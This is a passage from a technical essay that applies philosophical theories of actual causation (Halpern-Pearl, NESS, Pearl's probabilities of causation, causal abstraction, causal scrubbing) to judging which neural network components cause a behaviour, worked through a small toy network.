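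Holding variables fixed can also make an event count as a cause when it seems not to be one. In another of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train arrives either way. But if the model has a variable for "the train went left" and we hold it at 0, the train never arrives when the switch is left unflipped, so the flip counts as a cause of the arrival. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that this is a problem of principle for counterfactual accounts, because the strategy that solves overdetermination and preemption gives the wrong answer for switches.

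A network could contain such a switch, for instance a head that sends a name to one of two identical copying heads. If a researcher froze the idle copying head and flipped the switch, the behaviour would break, even though either switch setting works when nothing is frozen. Halpern handles such cases by discounting abnormal scenarios, such as a train that doesn't go left when the switch points left. A run with a frozen component can be off distribution in much the same way, so a researcher who relies on one should check whether the frozen value could plausibly occur alongside the changed value.

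### An ablation value is a choice of contrast

All of these verdicts depend on which alternative values the model allows. K outputs 1 on every prompt. If 1 is the only value allowed, AC2 can't be met, because there is no other value to set K to, and so K can't be a cause of anything. If 0 is allowed too, as it is in zero ablation but not in mean or resample ablation, K becomes a but-for cause of the "yes".

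Mackie argues that a causal claim is always relative to a "causal field", the range of cases within which the cause is supposed to make the difference. Exposure to radiation may explain why a man developed skin cancer now and not earlier, but it can't explain why he developed it when other exposed men didn't, because everyone in that field was exposed. Similarly, K belongs to the background if the field is the network's normal runs, but is a cause if the field also includes runs in which K is silent. Mackie thinks it is generally arbitrary whether we treat a feature as a condition or as part of the field, as long as we don't do both at once.

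Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* mentions a version of their definition that makes this choice explicit by limiting the test to a specified set of allowable settings. If the only allowable alternatives are the components' mean values, replacing all three components still gives a "yes", so no set of components satisfies AC2, and under this version the answer has no cause inside the network.

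Whether one component counts as a cause can also depend on the values allowed for another. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, imagines that Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. Under the NESS test, only Julie is a cause, because any sufficient set that includes her dose doesn't need Jane's. The modified definition gives the same result if Julie could have given nothing. But if her only alternative was half a dose, changing just one woman's choice could not have saved Bob, so the two choices together count as the cause. Dyrkolbotn asks why Jane's status should depend on what Julie might have done, and prefers to count anyone who contributed as a cause.

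The same case can arise with attention heads. Suppose a behaviour needs a total contribution of at least 1, and one head supplies 1 while a weaker head supplies 0.5. Zero-ablating the stronger head leaves 0.5, which breaks the behaviour, so that head is the cause and the weaker one is not part of it. Now suppose each head's mean is half its normal output. Mean-ablating the stronger head leaves 1 and mean-ablating the weaker head leaves 1.25, so the behaviour survives either ablation alone. Mean-ablating both leaves 0.75, which breaks it, so the pair is now the cause. The weaker head has become part of the cause because the stronger head was replaced with its mean instead of zero.

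### How strong must sufficiency be?

The NESS test does not define "sufficient" for a set of conditions. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) defines three strengths of sufficiency.

- Weak sufficiency: setting X to x produces the outcome when every other variable follows its own equation.
- Direct sufficiency: setting X to x produces the outcome whatever values all the other variables take.
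- Strong sufficiency: setting X to x fixes the values of a network N of variables, including the outcome, whatever values the variables outside N take.

Each of the three kinds of sufficiency can apply in every context or only in the actual one, which makes six definitions. Beckers combines these with two readings of "necessary". X is necessary on the contrastive reading if giving it some other value would make the set insufficient, and on the minimal reading if removing it from the set would do so. This gives twelve definitions of causation, of which several are equivalent and one cannot be satisfied.

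Strong sufficiency is close to sufficiency in isolation, with X as the input, N as the circuit and the remaining variables as its complement. Strong sufficiency is much more demanding because the circuit has to work for every replacement value given to the complement, not just a mean or resampled one. The components inside the circuit must also keep the same values, so a circuit that reached the right answer by a different internal route would fail.

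Beckers proves that Halpern's modified definition is equivalent to combining contrastive necessity with weak sufficiency in the actual context. He concludes that it captures the NESS idea, while the two earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions don't. The theorem gives this conclusion less support than it seems to, because forcing variables to the values they already have changes nothing. Every set of actual values, even the empty set, is therefore weakly sufficient for the actual outcome, and only the necessity condition can rule out a candidate cause. This is why the modified definition makes P and Q only parts of a cause, while Wright's test makes each of them a cause.

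Beckers recommends a definition that combines strong sufficiency with contrastive necessity. P = 1 and K = 1 guarantee a "yes" whatever Q does, but P = 0 and K = 1 don't, because Q might be 0. P is therefore a cause, and so is Q. Beckers argues that this definition does better than Halpern and Pearl's on their own examples and handles six other cases more consistently.

For circuits, the better definition depends on the purpose. Someone listing the components that do a job would want P and Q to count individually, as they do for Beckers. Someone trying to disable the behaviour learns more from the modified definition, which implies that both must be removed. Both definitions require choosing a contrast. Even under the minimal reading, which just drops K from the set, K matters only if it could have had another value.

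### Mueller's argument about interpretability

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that interpretability research has taken counterfactual theories of causation for granted and so shares two of their faults: it misses redundant causes, and it tends to treat dependence as transitive when it isn't.

Redundancy can hide causes even when the components aren't perfect duplicates. Suppose two neurons each push a later component almost to its maximum. Removing either one barely lowers that component's activity, so a search that tests neurons one at a time may discard both. Although the small effect is visible in a graded measurement, Mueller notes that researchers usually apply a cut-off, which sorts components into causes and non-causes. He also argues that missing a few components matters, because the omissions will be biased if networks encode some kinds of information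 more redundantly than others. *Representation in large language models* (2025) similarly cautions philosophers that unchanged behaviour after an ablation doesn't show that the ablated part had no role.

Mueller concedes that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model when he was writing. Several causes of one effect usually add up, in which case each has a measurable share. Later evidence, such as the OR gates that Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small, makes the problem look more real. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) mentions a very sparse circuit from a large language model in which no single connection is indispensable. However, OR labels depend on cut-offs, so components whose summed effect levels off could be labelled an OR gate even if none exactly duplicates another.

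Preemption was already familiar from backup heads. Mueller says that simple ablations would find the active cause and miss the backup, but this is true only if the backup compensates imperfectly. Ablating the name movers in the indirect-object circuit still had a small effect. If a backup compensates fully, ablating the active cause changes nothing, so the search misses both.

### Dependence is not transitive

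Mueller's other argument uses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The ducking depends on the boulder, and the hiker's survival depends on the ducking. But the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

The erasure that Rushing and Nanda described has this structure if a later neuron completely cancels a head's contribution. The neuron depends on the head and the logit depends on the neuron, but ablating the head doesn't change the logit. A circuit diagram with arrows from head to neuron and from neuron to output would wrongly suggest that the head affects the output.

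Definitions that build causation out of chains would wrongly make the boulder a cause of the hiker's survival. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* points out that Wright's full account includes such chains. The modified Halpern–Pearl definition correctly excludes the boulder, since the hiker survives without it whether or not we hold the ducking fixed. That definition does worse with the head and the neuron. Ablating the head while holding the neuron at its actual value lowers the logit, so the head counts as a cause of the logit's value, just as P did when R was frozen. A researcher can distinguish the two cases by looking at the ordinary run, where a backup is inactive but an eraser is active.

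Mueller takes from Halpern two conditions that together guarantee transitivity from A through B to C. A must be able to bring about every value of B, and B must lie on every path from A to C. The boulder example fails the second condition because the boulder could also reach the hiker directly. Individual neurons will rarely meet either condition, because many neurons influence B at once and the number of paths around B grows exponentially with the number of layers. The whole residual stream at one layer would be a suitable bottleneck, but it is too large to interpret as a single unit.

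Mueller shows the problem in practice with Pythia-70M, a small language model. Earlier researchers had found a circuit that predicts "4" after a list numbered 1 to 3. Its nodes were features, which are directions in the model's activations that are easier to interpret than neurons and are found by a separately trained network called a sparse autoencoder. One feature in the layer-3 attention output promoted the next item in a sequence. This feature had no incoming connections in the circuit, so the circuit didn't explain how the model computed the feature.

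Mueller ran the same search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the final logit difference. The search found first-layer features that detect particular numbers. These feed features that detect lists of numbers in any order, which feed features for increasing sequences. A parallel route leads from features for commas to features for commas within lists of numbers. The search also found a feature for numbered citations, probably because that dataset contains many citations.

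The case shows that a search for features that affect the output can miss the features that cause an intermediate one. It is weaker evidence of non-transitivity, because the missing features may have affected the output by less than the cut-off. Mueller also labelled the features by hand and calls the result an anecdote.

### Do Mueller's remedies work?

Mueller recommends testing each component by ablating it when it is active and injecting a high activation when it is not. A component counts if either intervention has the expected effect. This test finds P and Q, as denoising did. Injecting a 1 at R takes the sum to 2, so the test also finds R, which denoising missed.

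However, the injected value needs a limit. Raising K from 1 to 1.4 on a corrupted prompt also produces a "yes", although K never outputs 1.4 on its own and its output doesn't differ between the prompts. Any component that adds to the sum would pass if the experimenter injected a large enough value. Like noising and denoising, the remedy fails when a behaviour requires (A₁ OR A₂) AND (B₁ OR B₂). The modified definition correctly identifies {A₁, A₂} and {B₁, B₂} as causes, but finding them requires testing pairs.

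Mueller suggests finding such sets with a greedy search, which adds the component with the largest effect at each step, instead of trying every set. Neither P nor Q has an effect on its own, so the search either stops at the first step or picks at random. Greedy search should do better when redundancy is partial and each component has some effect on its own.

More varied data can help distinguish components that aren't true duplicates. In Mueller's example, one neuron detects geographical terms and another detects political ones, and both support predicting the name of a country. They may look redundant on a narrow dataset but not on a broader one. If some prompts activate P but not Q, then P is a but-for cause of the "yes" on those prompts. If every possible prompt activates either both P and Q or neither, no dataset will separate them.

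To handle non-transitivity, Mueller advises reading each arrow in a circuit as a claim only about the two components it connects, and keeping some components that affect later components without measurably affecting the output. This advice has few drawbacks for reading diagrams, but it sets no natural limit on which components to include when building them, as the citation feature shows. Mueller would choose the components that do most to shorten the description of what the network computes.

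Mueller still thinks counterfactual methods are the most practical ones for neural networks, where interventions are easy, and this seems right. The faults he describes are mainly faults of the but-for test when it is applied to one component at a time. Halpern's definition is also counterfactual, and it handles both P with Q and P with R, but it requires a search over sets of components to change and sets to freeze.

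### Computing actual causes in networks

Recent software can carry out that search, but mostly for a network's inputs. In *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) find every minimal cause of a prediction under the modified definition. In their example, a network rates a loan applicant as high risk from five yes-or-no facts, including high income and high expenses. The user must supply a causal model of how these facts influence one another. Only the facts about the applicant can be causes, and the network's neurons just calculate the risk score.

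Their algorithm tests combinations in groups. It calculates upper and lower bounds on the score for each group, discards the group if the prediction can't change, and splits it if the bounds are inconclusive. It handled models with up to 28 variables within three minutes per case. Each variable can be changed, frozen or left to follow its equation, so 28 variables give 3²⁸, or about 2.3 × 10¹³, combinations. The 144 heads of GPT-2 Small would give about 5 × 10⁶⁸, even if each head had only two possible values. In 68.7% of the test cases, the prediction had more than one minimal cause, so a method that returned only one would usually have missed others.

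*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) replaces the exhaustive search with sampling. In one of its examples, a bank checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. Changing her gender alone wouldn't have helped, because the bank would then have checked her credit and rejected her anyway. But if we hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check, changing her gender would have gotten her accepted. This reveals her gender as the cause, just as holding R at 0 reveals P.

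Halpern's definition requires that at least one set of frozen variables reveal a dependence. Urbaniak and colleagues instead average over many such sets to produce a score, which also draws on Pearl's probabilities of causation. On a synthetic model, the scores agreed with actual causality in all ten checks, including cases of overdetermination and preemption. Sampling can miss a cause that only a few frozen sets reveal, and they acknowledge that finding one can take as much computation as an exhaustive search in the worst case. Their method assigns responsibility to the variables of a causal model, which may contain neural networks, but they don't use it to find parts of a circuit.

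*What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) analyses which elements of a small network caused others to enter their next state. It averages over all the states the other elements could have, rather than fixing them at their actual values. Two of the four combinations of Q and K produce "yes" when P is 1, but only one does when P is 0. P therefore makes a difference on average, even though on the actual run Q would have produced "yes" without it. However, the average includes states that the network never enters, such as K = 0.

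*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* is closer to current circuit research. It ablates every subset of a small group of internal neurons to measure how far a single ablation understates or overstates a neuron's role. This covers the version of Halpern's test in which nothing is frozen, for sets within the group, so it would identify P and Q as a pair. If R were the backup, it would still fail to identify P alone as the cause, because ablating P releases R, and ablating both makes R look like part of the cause.

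## Can a component be partly necessary or sufficient?

Experimenters usually report necessity and sufficiency as scores, not as a yes or no. If ablating a head removes 30% of the output metric on average, the head might supply 30% of the metric on every prompt, or all of it on 30% of prompts and none on the rest.

Two variants of the example network have this property. In one, Q is weak and outputs only 0.7 on every target prompt. In the other, Q is patchy and outputs 1 on 70% of target prompts and 0 on the rest. P and K work as before. Ablating P means resampling it from a corrupted prompt.

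| Q | Share of target prompts | Normal sum | Sum without P | Answer without P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 2 | 1.7 | "yes" |
| Patchy | 70% | 2 | 2 | "yes" |
| Patchy | 30% | 2 | 1 | "no" |

Ablating P lowers the sum by 0.3 on average whether Q is weak or patchy. However, P is never necessary for the answer when Q is weak, but is fully necessary on 30% of target prompts when Q is patchy.

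Counting answers instead of averaging the sum distinguishes the two variants. Li and Subramani use a score of this sort:

necessity = (accuracy after ablating a random set − accuracy after ablating the circuit) / normal accuracy.

Accuracy can also be misleading because it measures only the net change. If ablating a head makes 30 correct answers wrong and 30 wrong answers correct, accuracy stays the same even though the head determined whether 60 answers were correct. These changes are visible only if the results are recorded for each prompt.

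### Prompts that use different components

The components that matter can vary greatly from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, keeping the 10% of components with the highest scores. They built a task circuit from the components that appeared in at least half of these circuits. With heads and MLP layers as components, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each prompt's own circuit. With individual neurons, it covered 3.9%, but ablating these few shared neurons still greatly reduced accuracy.

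*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced which earlier outputs cause each attention head to attend where it does, using a single run of the model per prompt. On the indirect-object task, the circuits fell into clusters. In GPT-2 the clusters depended on the order of the names, and in Pythia-160M they depended on smaller changes of wording. The heads received different signals in different clusters, so the models had more than one way to find the right name.

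Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a sharper split in how GPT-2 Small makes verbs agree with their subjects. The sentence templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. In one case, they patched a circuit from one sentence in another to encourage plural verbs, but the model favoured singular verbs instead. They argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in endless ways.

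A middling score can result from averaging over different kinds of prompts. A head that is necessary for one template and has no effect on another will look half necessary on a dataset that mixes the two, although it isn't half necessary on any prompt. Scoring each template separately would avoid this, provided the researcher knows which templates to separate.

### Pearl's three probabilities

Judea Pearl proposed a way to measure how often a cause is necessary or sufficient. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2013) defines these measures for a possible cause X and an effect Y, each either true or false. Y₁ is the value Y would take if X were made true, and Y₀ is the value Y would take if X were made false.

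- Probability of necessity: PN = P(Y₀ is false, given that X and Y are both true).
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y₁ is true, given that X and Y are both false).
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(Y₁ is true and Y₀ is false).

For a component, X can stand for "the component is active" and Y for "the behaviour occurs", with probabilities taken over prompts. The probability of necessity (PN) is the share of prompts with both the component active and the behaviour present where switching the component off would stop the behaviour. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of prompts with neither where switching the component on would produce the behaviour. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of all prompts where the behaviour would occur with the component on but not with it off.

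In this example, the network has the patchy Q, and half of all prompts are target prompts and half are corrupted prompts. On target prompts, P is active and the answer is "yes". Setting P to 0 changes the answer only on the 30% of target prompts where Q is inactive, so PN = 0.3. On corrupted prompts, P is inactive and the answer is "no". Setting P to 1 always changes the answer to "yes", so PS = 1. Over all prompts, P determines the answer on 30% of the target half and 100% of the corrupted half, so PNS = 0.65.

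Tian and Pearl give an identity that connects the three values:

PNS = P(X and Y both true) × PN + P(X and Y both false) × PS.

For P, this gives 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, as it should. The same calculation gives the following results for the other components, with 0 as K's inactive value.

| Component | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.3 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Q (patchy) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| K | 1 | undefined | 0.5 |

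K has no PS because it is never inactive on its own. Q and K have the same PNS for opposite reasons. Q is sufficient but never necessary, while K is always necessary but can't produce a "yes" on a corrupted prompt. PNS also depends on the mix of prompts. If only 10% were target prompts, P's PNS would rise to 0.93, while its PN and PS would stay the same. Reporting PN and PS separately is therefore more informative.

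### What averages can establish

Someone who only watched this network would get P's necessity badly wrong. The answer is "yes" whenever P is active and "no" whenever it isn't. Epidemiologists often estimate PN from such data with the excess risk ratio,

(P(Y given X) − P(Y given not X)) / P(Y given X),

which here equals 1. The true value is 0.3, because target prompts activate Q as well as P. Tian and Pearl's formula for this kind of confounding adds a correction, which is −0.7 in this case.

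Calculating the correction requires an intervention. If an experimenter sets P to 1 on every prompt, the answer is always "yes", while setting P to 0 gives "yes" on 35% of prompts. The difference, 0.65, equals PNS. PN can also be calculated from averages, as (0.5 − 0.35) / 0.5 = 0.3. The first 0.5 is the normal rate of "yes", and the second is the share of prompts on which P is active and the answer is "yes".

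These shortcuts require monotonicity, which means that activating the component never turns a "yes" into a "no". That holds for P, but it can fail for heads that help on some prompts and interfere on others. Suppose a behaviour occurs on half of all prompts when a head is forced on, and also on half when it is forced off. The head's average effect is zero, but PNS could be anything from 0, if the head never changes the outcome, to 0.5, if it causes the behaviour on half of the prompts and prevents it on the other half.

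An experimenter can run a neural network on every prompt with and without the component, then count the prompts on which the output changes. A medical trial can't make this comparison for each patient, because no patient can both take and not take the drug at the same time.

PN averages the but-for test over prompts, so it has the same faults. If a normally inactive backup takes over whenever P fails, P's PN is 0. Urbaniak and colleagues criticise Pearl's probabilities for this fault, which arises because everything downstream of the change can respond, instead of some of it being held at its actual values.

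### Can patching support claims about a single prompt?

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in their position paper, *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, that patching supports weaker claims than researchers often make. They rely on Pearl's "causal ladder". The first rung, association, concerns whether A goes with B. The second, intervention, concerns whether changing A changes B. The third, counterfactuals, concerns whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input. Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one.

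Joshi and colleagues place ablation and patching on the middle rung, because these experiments measure how a change to the activations of S shifts the output on average over a set of prompts. Necessity belongs on the top rung. If y(x₀) is the network's output on prompt x₀, and y with the subscript S←0 is the output it would have given with S at zero, the claim is

y_{S←0}(x₀) ≠ y(x₀).

Pearl evaluates such a claim in three steps: inferring the hidden background conditions from what actually happened (abduction), changing the variable in question (action), and working out the consequences while keeping the background conditions fixed (prediction). Joshi and colleagues say that patching performs the action step but lacks the structural model that the other two steps need.

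Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them to see how common the problem is. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence. The comparison relied on verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which they admit may just be the field's convention, so the figure is better read as a count of possible overstatements.

The argument about patching has a strong reply. Abduction is hard in medicine because a doctor can't observe everything about a patient that affects recovery. A neural network has no such hidden conditions, and its code is the structural model, so running the code computes the prediction. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* likewise says that for a fixed prompt and corruption, rerunning the network gives a component's effect exactly. If the model chooses its output tokens at random, the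 experimenter also has to reuse the same random draws, which software can do.

One of Joshi and colleagues' examples fits this reply. They ask what a model would have output after "The Eiffel Tower is in" if its fifth layer had carried the activation from "The Colosseum is in". Anyone with the weights can run that experiment and see the answer. They list as an open question when patching matches a true counterfactual in transformers. For claims about activations on one prompt, patching seems to match one whenever the experimenter reruns that prompt and specifies what to change and what to freeze.

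The reply answers only part of the argument. Most published results are averages, and a PN of 0.3 doesn't show which prompts P was necessary on. Publishing the result for each prompt would fix that without any new theory.

Determinism also doesn't settle which counterfactual a researcher means. If P has a silent backup, the result of noising P depends on whether the experimenter freezes the backup. Both results are exact, but they measure the effects of different counterfactuals. The zero in Joshi and colleagues' formula is also a choice of counterfactual.

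Their argument is strongest for claims about concepts. "The model would have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful" is a counterfactual about recognition, and the code has no variable with that name. The researcher first has to show which activations represent recognition, and rerunning the network doesn't do this by itself. An exact result on one prompt also doesn't show what would happen on prompts nobody has run.

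### Testing circuits against chance

Researchers who use graded scores also have to decide how large a score must be to mean anything. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) use statistical tests to decide this in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They reject a null hypothesis only if the data would be improbable under it, using a 5% significance level.

| Test | Null hypothesis |
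|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit scores higher than the network on 40% to 60% of prompts |
| Independence | The network's score without the circuit is statistically independent of its normal score |
| Minimality | Removing a given connection changes the circuit's score more than removing a random added connection does, over 90% of the time |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time |
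| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit less than 90% of the time |

A circuit passes the tests for equivalence, independence and minimality if the data do not reject the null hypothesis. It passes the tests for sufficiency and partial necessity only if they do. "Partial" here means that the circuit matters more than a random one, not that it has a partial effect or that it has a full effect on only some prompts.

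Shi and colleagues tested six circuits. Two came from small transformers compiled from programs, so their true circuits are known. Earlier researchers had found the other four in trained models: the indirect-object circuit, the docstring circuit, the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, and the greater-than circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

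| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: reverse a sequence | pass | pass | pass |
| Compiled: proportion of "x" | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |

In the caption of their results table, a tick means that the null hypothesis was rejected, which would reverse these verdicts, but in their discussion they treat a tick as a pass.

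Circuits can fail these tests without being arbitrary. In the sufficiency test, the indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the network's connections. But both contain surplus parts. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit and about half from the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

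The results on partial necessity depended on which random circuits were used for comparison. Removing any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from its complement, but this was not true of every circuit when the random circuits came from the whole network. For the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, removing the candidate circuit did more damage than removing the entire network. This happened when Shi and colleagues replaced the removed components' activations with those from a corrupted prompt, but not when they replaced them with zeros. They conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

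Passing one of the first three tests is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there may simply be too little data to reject the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference.

Another weakness of the independence test is that a set of components can pass even if removing it changes nothing. In the original example network, the sum on target prompts is always 2, with or without P. A constant is statistically independent of everything, so {P} passes. This is less likely with real scores because they vary between prompts, but the test still measures whether two scores are related rather than how much performance remains.

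Under a literal reading of the equivalence formula, a circuit that matched the network exactly on every prompt would fail, because it would never score higher than the network.

### How much do scores vary between samples?

A circuit score is an estimate from a finite set of prompts, and a different set can give a different result. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* measured this variation at several stages. In GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was about half the mean. With EAP, which estimates these effects quickly instead of running every intervention, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

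The circuits are uncertain too. The researchers drew 100 new datasets by sampling the original prompts with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between two of these circuits was 0.561, where overlap is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less than resampling did, with an average overlap of 0.799. This is compatible with the split between templates that Wu and colleagues found, because they compared circuits for individual prompts, whereas these circuits came from scores averaged over a dataset.

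Part of the instability comes from the search method. Wu and colleagues replaced EAP-IG's scoring rule with one based on how each activation changes as the input moves from the corrupted prompt to the target prompt. The resulting circuits were similarly faithful and overlapped at least as much across samples, often more.

The same circuit can get different faithfulness scores on different test prompts. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models (2026)* estimated how large this difference can be, and with 200 prompts per task variant, the median was 5.6 percentage points. A gap of two or three points between two circuits tested on samples of that size is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

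Miller and colleagues are concerned by large differences between individual prompts, and recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average. Wu and colleagues think the most extreme scores are largely harmless. For one prompt, the error (where 0 is a perfect match) rose from 0.267 for a circuit with 31 connections to about 80 for a larger circuit. Such values usually came from prompts with a denominator close to zero, as with the outliers in the indirect-object scores. Without the division, the error tended to be smaller on these prompts than on others.

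This explains the outliers, but those prompts still matter for claims of necessity. When the network only slightly prefers one answer, a small absolute error can change which one it prefers. A researcher who cares which answer the network gives should therefore count these changes directly, instead of discarding the prompts or trusting their percentage scores.

Researchers could also report the uncertainty in a patching score. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats the score as an average over stated distributions of prompts and interventions, and calculates a confidence interval for it. The interval remains valid even if the experimenter decides when to stop by watching the results, or concentrates on prompts where the circuit seems likely to fail. A method that adapts to the observed variance needed 10 to 30 times less testing than a simpler one. But the interval describes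 only the average, so a narrow interval around 0.3 is consistent with either a weak Q or a patchy one.

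## What does causal abstraction require of a component?

Causal abstraction requires a component or set of components to play the role of a variable in a proposed algorithm. The researcher writes down the steps that the network supposedly follows and matches each step to some components. If the match is right, changing those components should have the same effect as changing the corresponding step. Ablation, by contrast, can show that an attention head matters for making a verb agree with its subject, but not whether the head finds the subject, records its number or does something else.

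*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the full theory. It treats ablation as a special case in which the algorithm's only internal variable records whether the ablation has taken place. Because this algorithm has no variable for the concept under study, the experiment can show that the network uses the concept but not how.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

The definitions need two causal models. The low-level model L is the network, with activations as its variables. The high-level model H is the proposed algorithm. For the example network, H could have three variables: the prompt, a true-or-false variable T for "target present", and the answer, which is "yes" exactly when T is true.

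An alignment between the two models has two parts:

- Each variable X of the algorithm gets its own non-empty set of network variables, Π_X. The sets don't overlap, and a leftover set holds everything unmatched.
- A map π_X translates the activations of Π_X into values of X. Every value of X must have at least one matching activation, but some activations may have no translation.

For example, if Π_T is {P, Q}, π_T translates (1, 1) as true and (0, 0) as false. It leaves (1, 0) untranslated because P and Q never take those values together on an ordinary run.

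The maps π together give a function τ, which translates a complete state of the network into a state of the algorithm. They also give a function ω, which translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. H is a "constructive abstraction" of L if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

τ(state of L after i) = state of H after ω(i).

Causal abstraction requires intervention and translation to commute, meaning that intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that two models can agree under interventions even when nothing shows where the network represents each variable. The alignment supplies that information, which makes the definition a claim about particular components.

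Experimenters usually test an alignment with interchange interventions. They run the network on a source input, record the activations of Π_X, and insert them into a run on a base input. They then make the same exchange in the algorithm. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of exchanges after which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task on four shapes. Y₁ records whether the first two shapes match, Y₂ records whether the last two match, and the output is true if Y₁ and Y₂ are equal. Suppose the base is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square. Then Y₁ is true, Y₂ is false and the output is false. The source is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle, so its Y₂ is true. Copying Y₂ from the source into the base should change the output to true. In a small network they built by hand, copying the four neurons matched to Y₂ does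 that. With three kinds of shape there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 pairs of base and source for each variable. The hand-built network agrees with the algorithm on all of them, and also when the exchange replaces both variables at once.

The second hidden layer of that network is in the leftover set, although the network can't answer without it. So a component left out of an alignment may still be necessary. It may carry out a step that the algorithm describes in less detail.

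### Scoring P, Q and K

In the example network, let the base and the source each be a target prompt or a corrupted prompt, giving four equally likely pairs. After T is exchanged, the algorithm always gives the source's answer. The last three columns show the network's answer after each set is copied from the source.

| Base | Source | Algorithm | {P, Q} | {P} | {K} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Target | "yes" | "yes" | "yes" | "yes" |
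| Target | Corrupted | "no" | "no" | "yes" | "yes" |
| Corrupted | Target | "yes" | "yes" | "yes" | "no" |
| Corrupted | Corrupted | "no" | "no" | "no" | "no" |
| Accuracy | | | 100% | 75% | 50% |

The second row is a noising experiment and the third is a denoising experiment. P fails only the noising row, because Q is still active. In the other two rows the exchange changes nothing, so any set of components passes them, including the empty set. The lowest possible accuracy is therefore 50%. If only the noising and denoising rows counted, the scores would be 100%, 50% and 0%.

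K can't be formally aligned with T because it outputs 1 on both kinds of prompt, and no map can translate 1 as both true and false.

Adding K to {P, Q} keeps the accuracy at 100%, because copying K replaces a 1 with a 1, so a perfect score doesn't mean the set is minimal. In any network that solves its task, copying every internal activation from the source run reproduces that run. Aligning T with the whole interior therefore gets a perfect score without showing where in the interior T is represented.

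A set can also score perfectly when one of its members doesn't represent the variable. Suppose the silent backup R replaces Q. P alone still scores 75%, because R takes over when P receives a 0. The set {P, R} scores 100%, although R outputs 0 on both kinds of prompt and so carries no information about the target. Including R helps only because copying its 0 stops it from taking over.

The score also depends on the algorithm. An alternative algorithm has two variables, T₁ and T₂, which each record whether the target is present, and it answers "yes" if either is true. T₁ is matched to P and T₂ to Q in the original network. Copying P from a corrupted prompt into a run on a target prompt makes T₁ false but leaves T₂ true, so the algorithm answers "yes", as the network does, and the accuracy is 100%. P therefore passes as one of two records of the target, which is a more accurate description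 of a redundant component than the network's only record, the role in which P fails.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests a whole explanation at once. A hypothesis consists of the network drawn as a graph, a simpler graph that explains it, and a correspondence that assigns each node of the explanation to a node of the network. The procedure starts at the output and works backwards, replacing activations in two ways:

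- If a node corresponds to a step in the explanation, its new activation comes from a random input on which that step has the same value.
- If a node corresponds to nothing in the explanation, its new activation comes from any random input.

The procedure rebuilds an activation of the first kind from earlier nodes instead of copying it. It scrubs those nodes in the same way, so one run can mix activations from dozens of inputs. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should perform as well as before.

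Leaving a component out of a hypothesis is therefore a claim about it. According to Redwood Research, the claim is that the behaviour may depend on the component having its usual range of activations, but not on which input produced them. This is why the procedure resamples activations instead of replacing them with zeros or means. By this standard K is irrelevant, even though the network can't output "yes" without it. Causal abstraction differs in that omitted components in the leftover set keep responding to the rest of the run.

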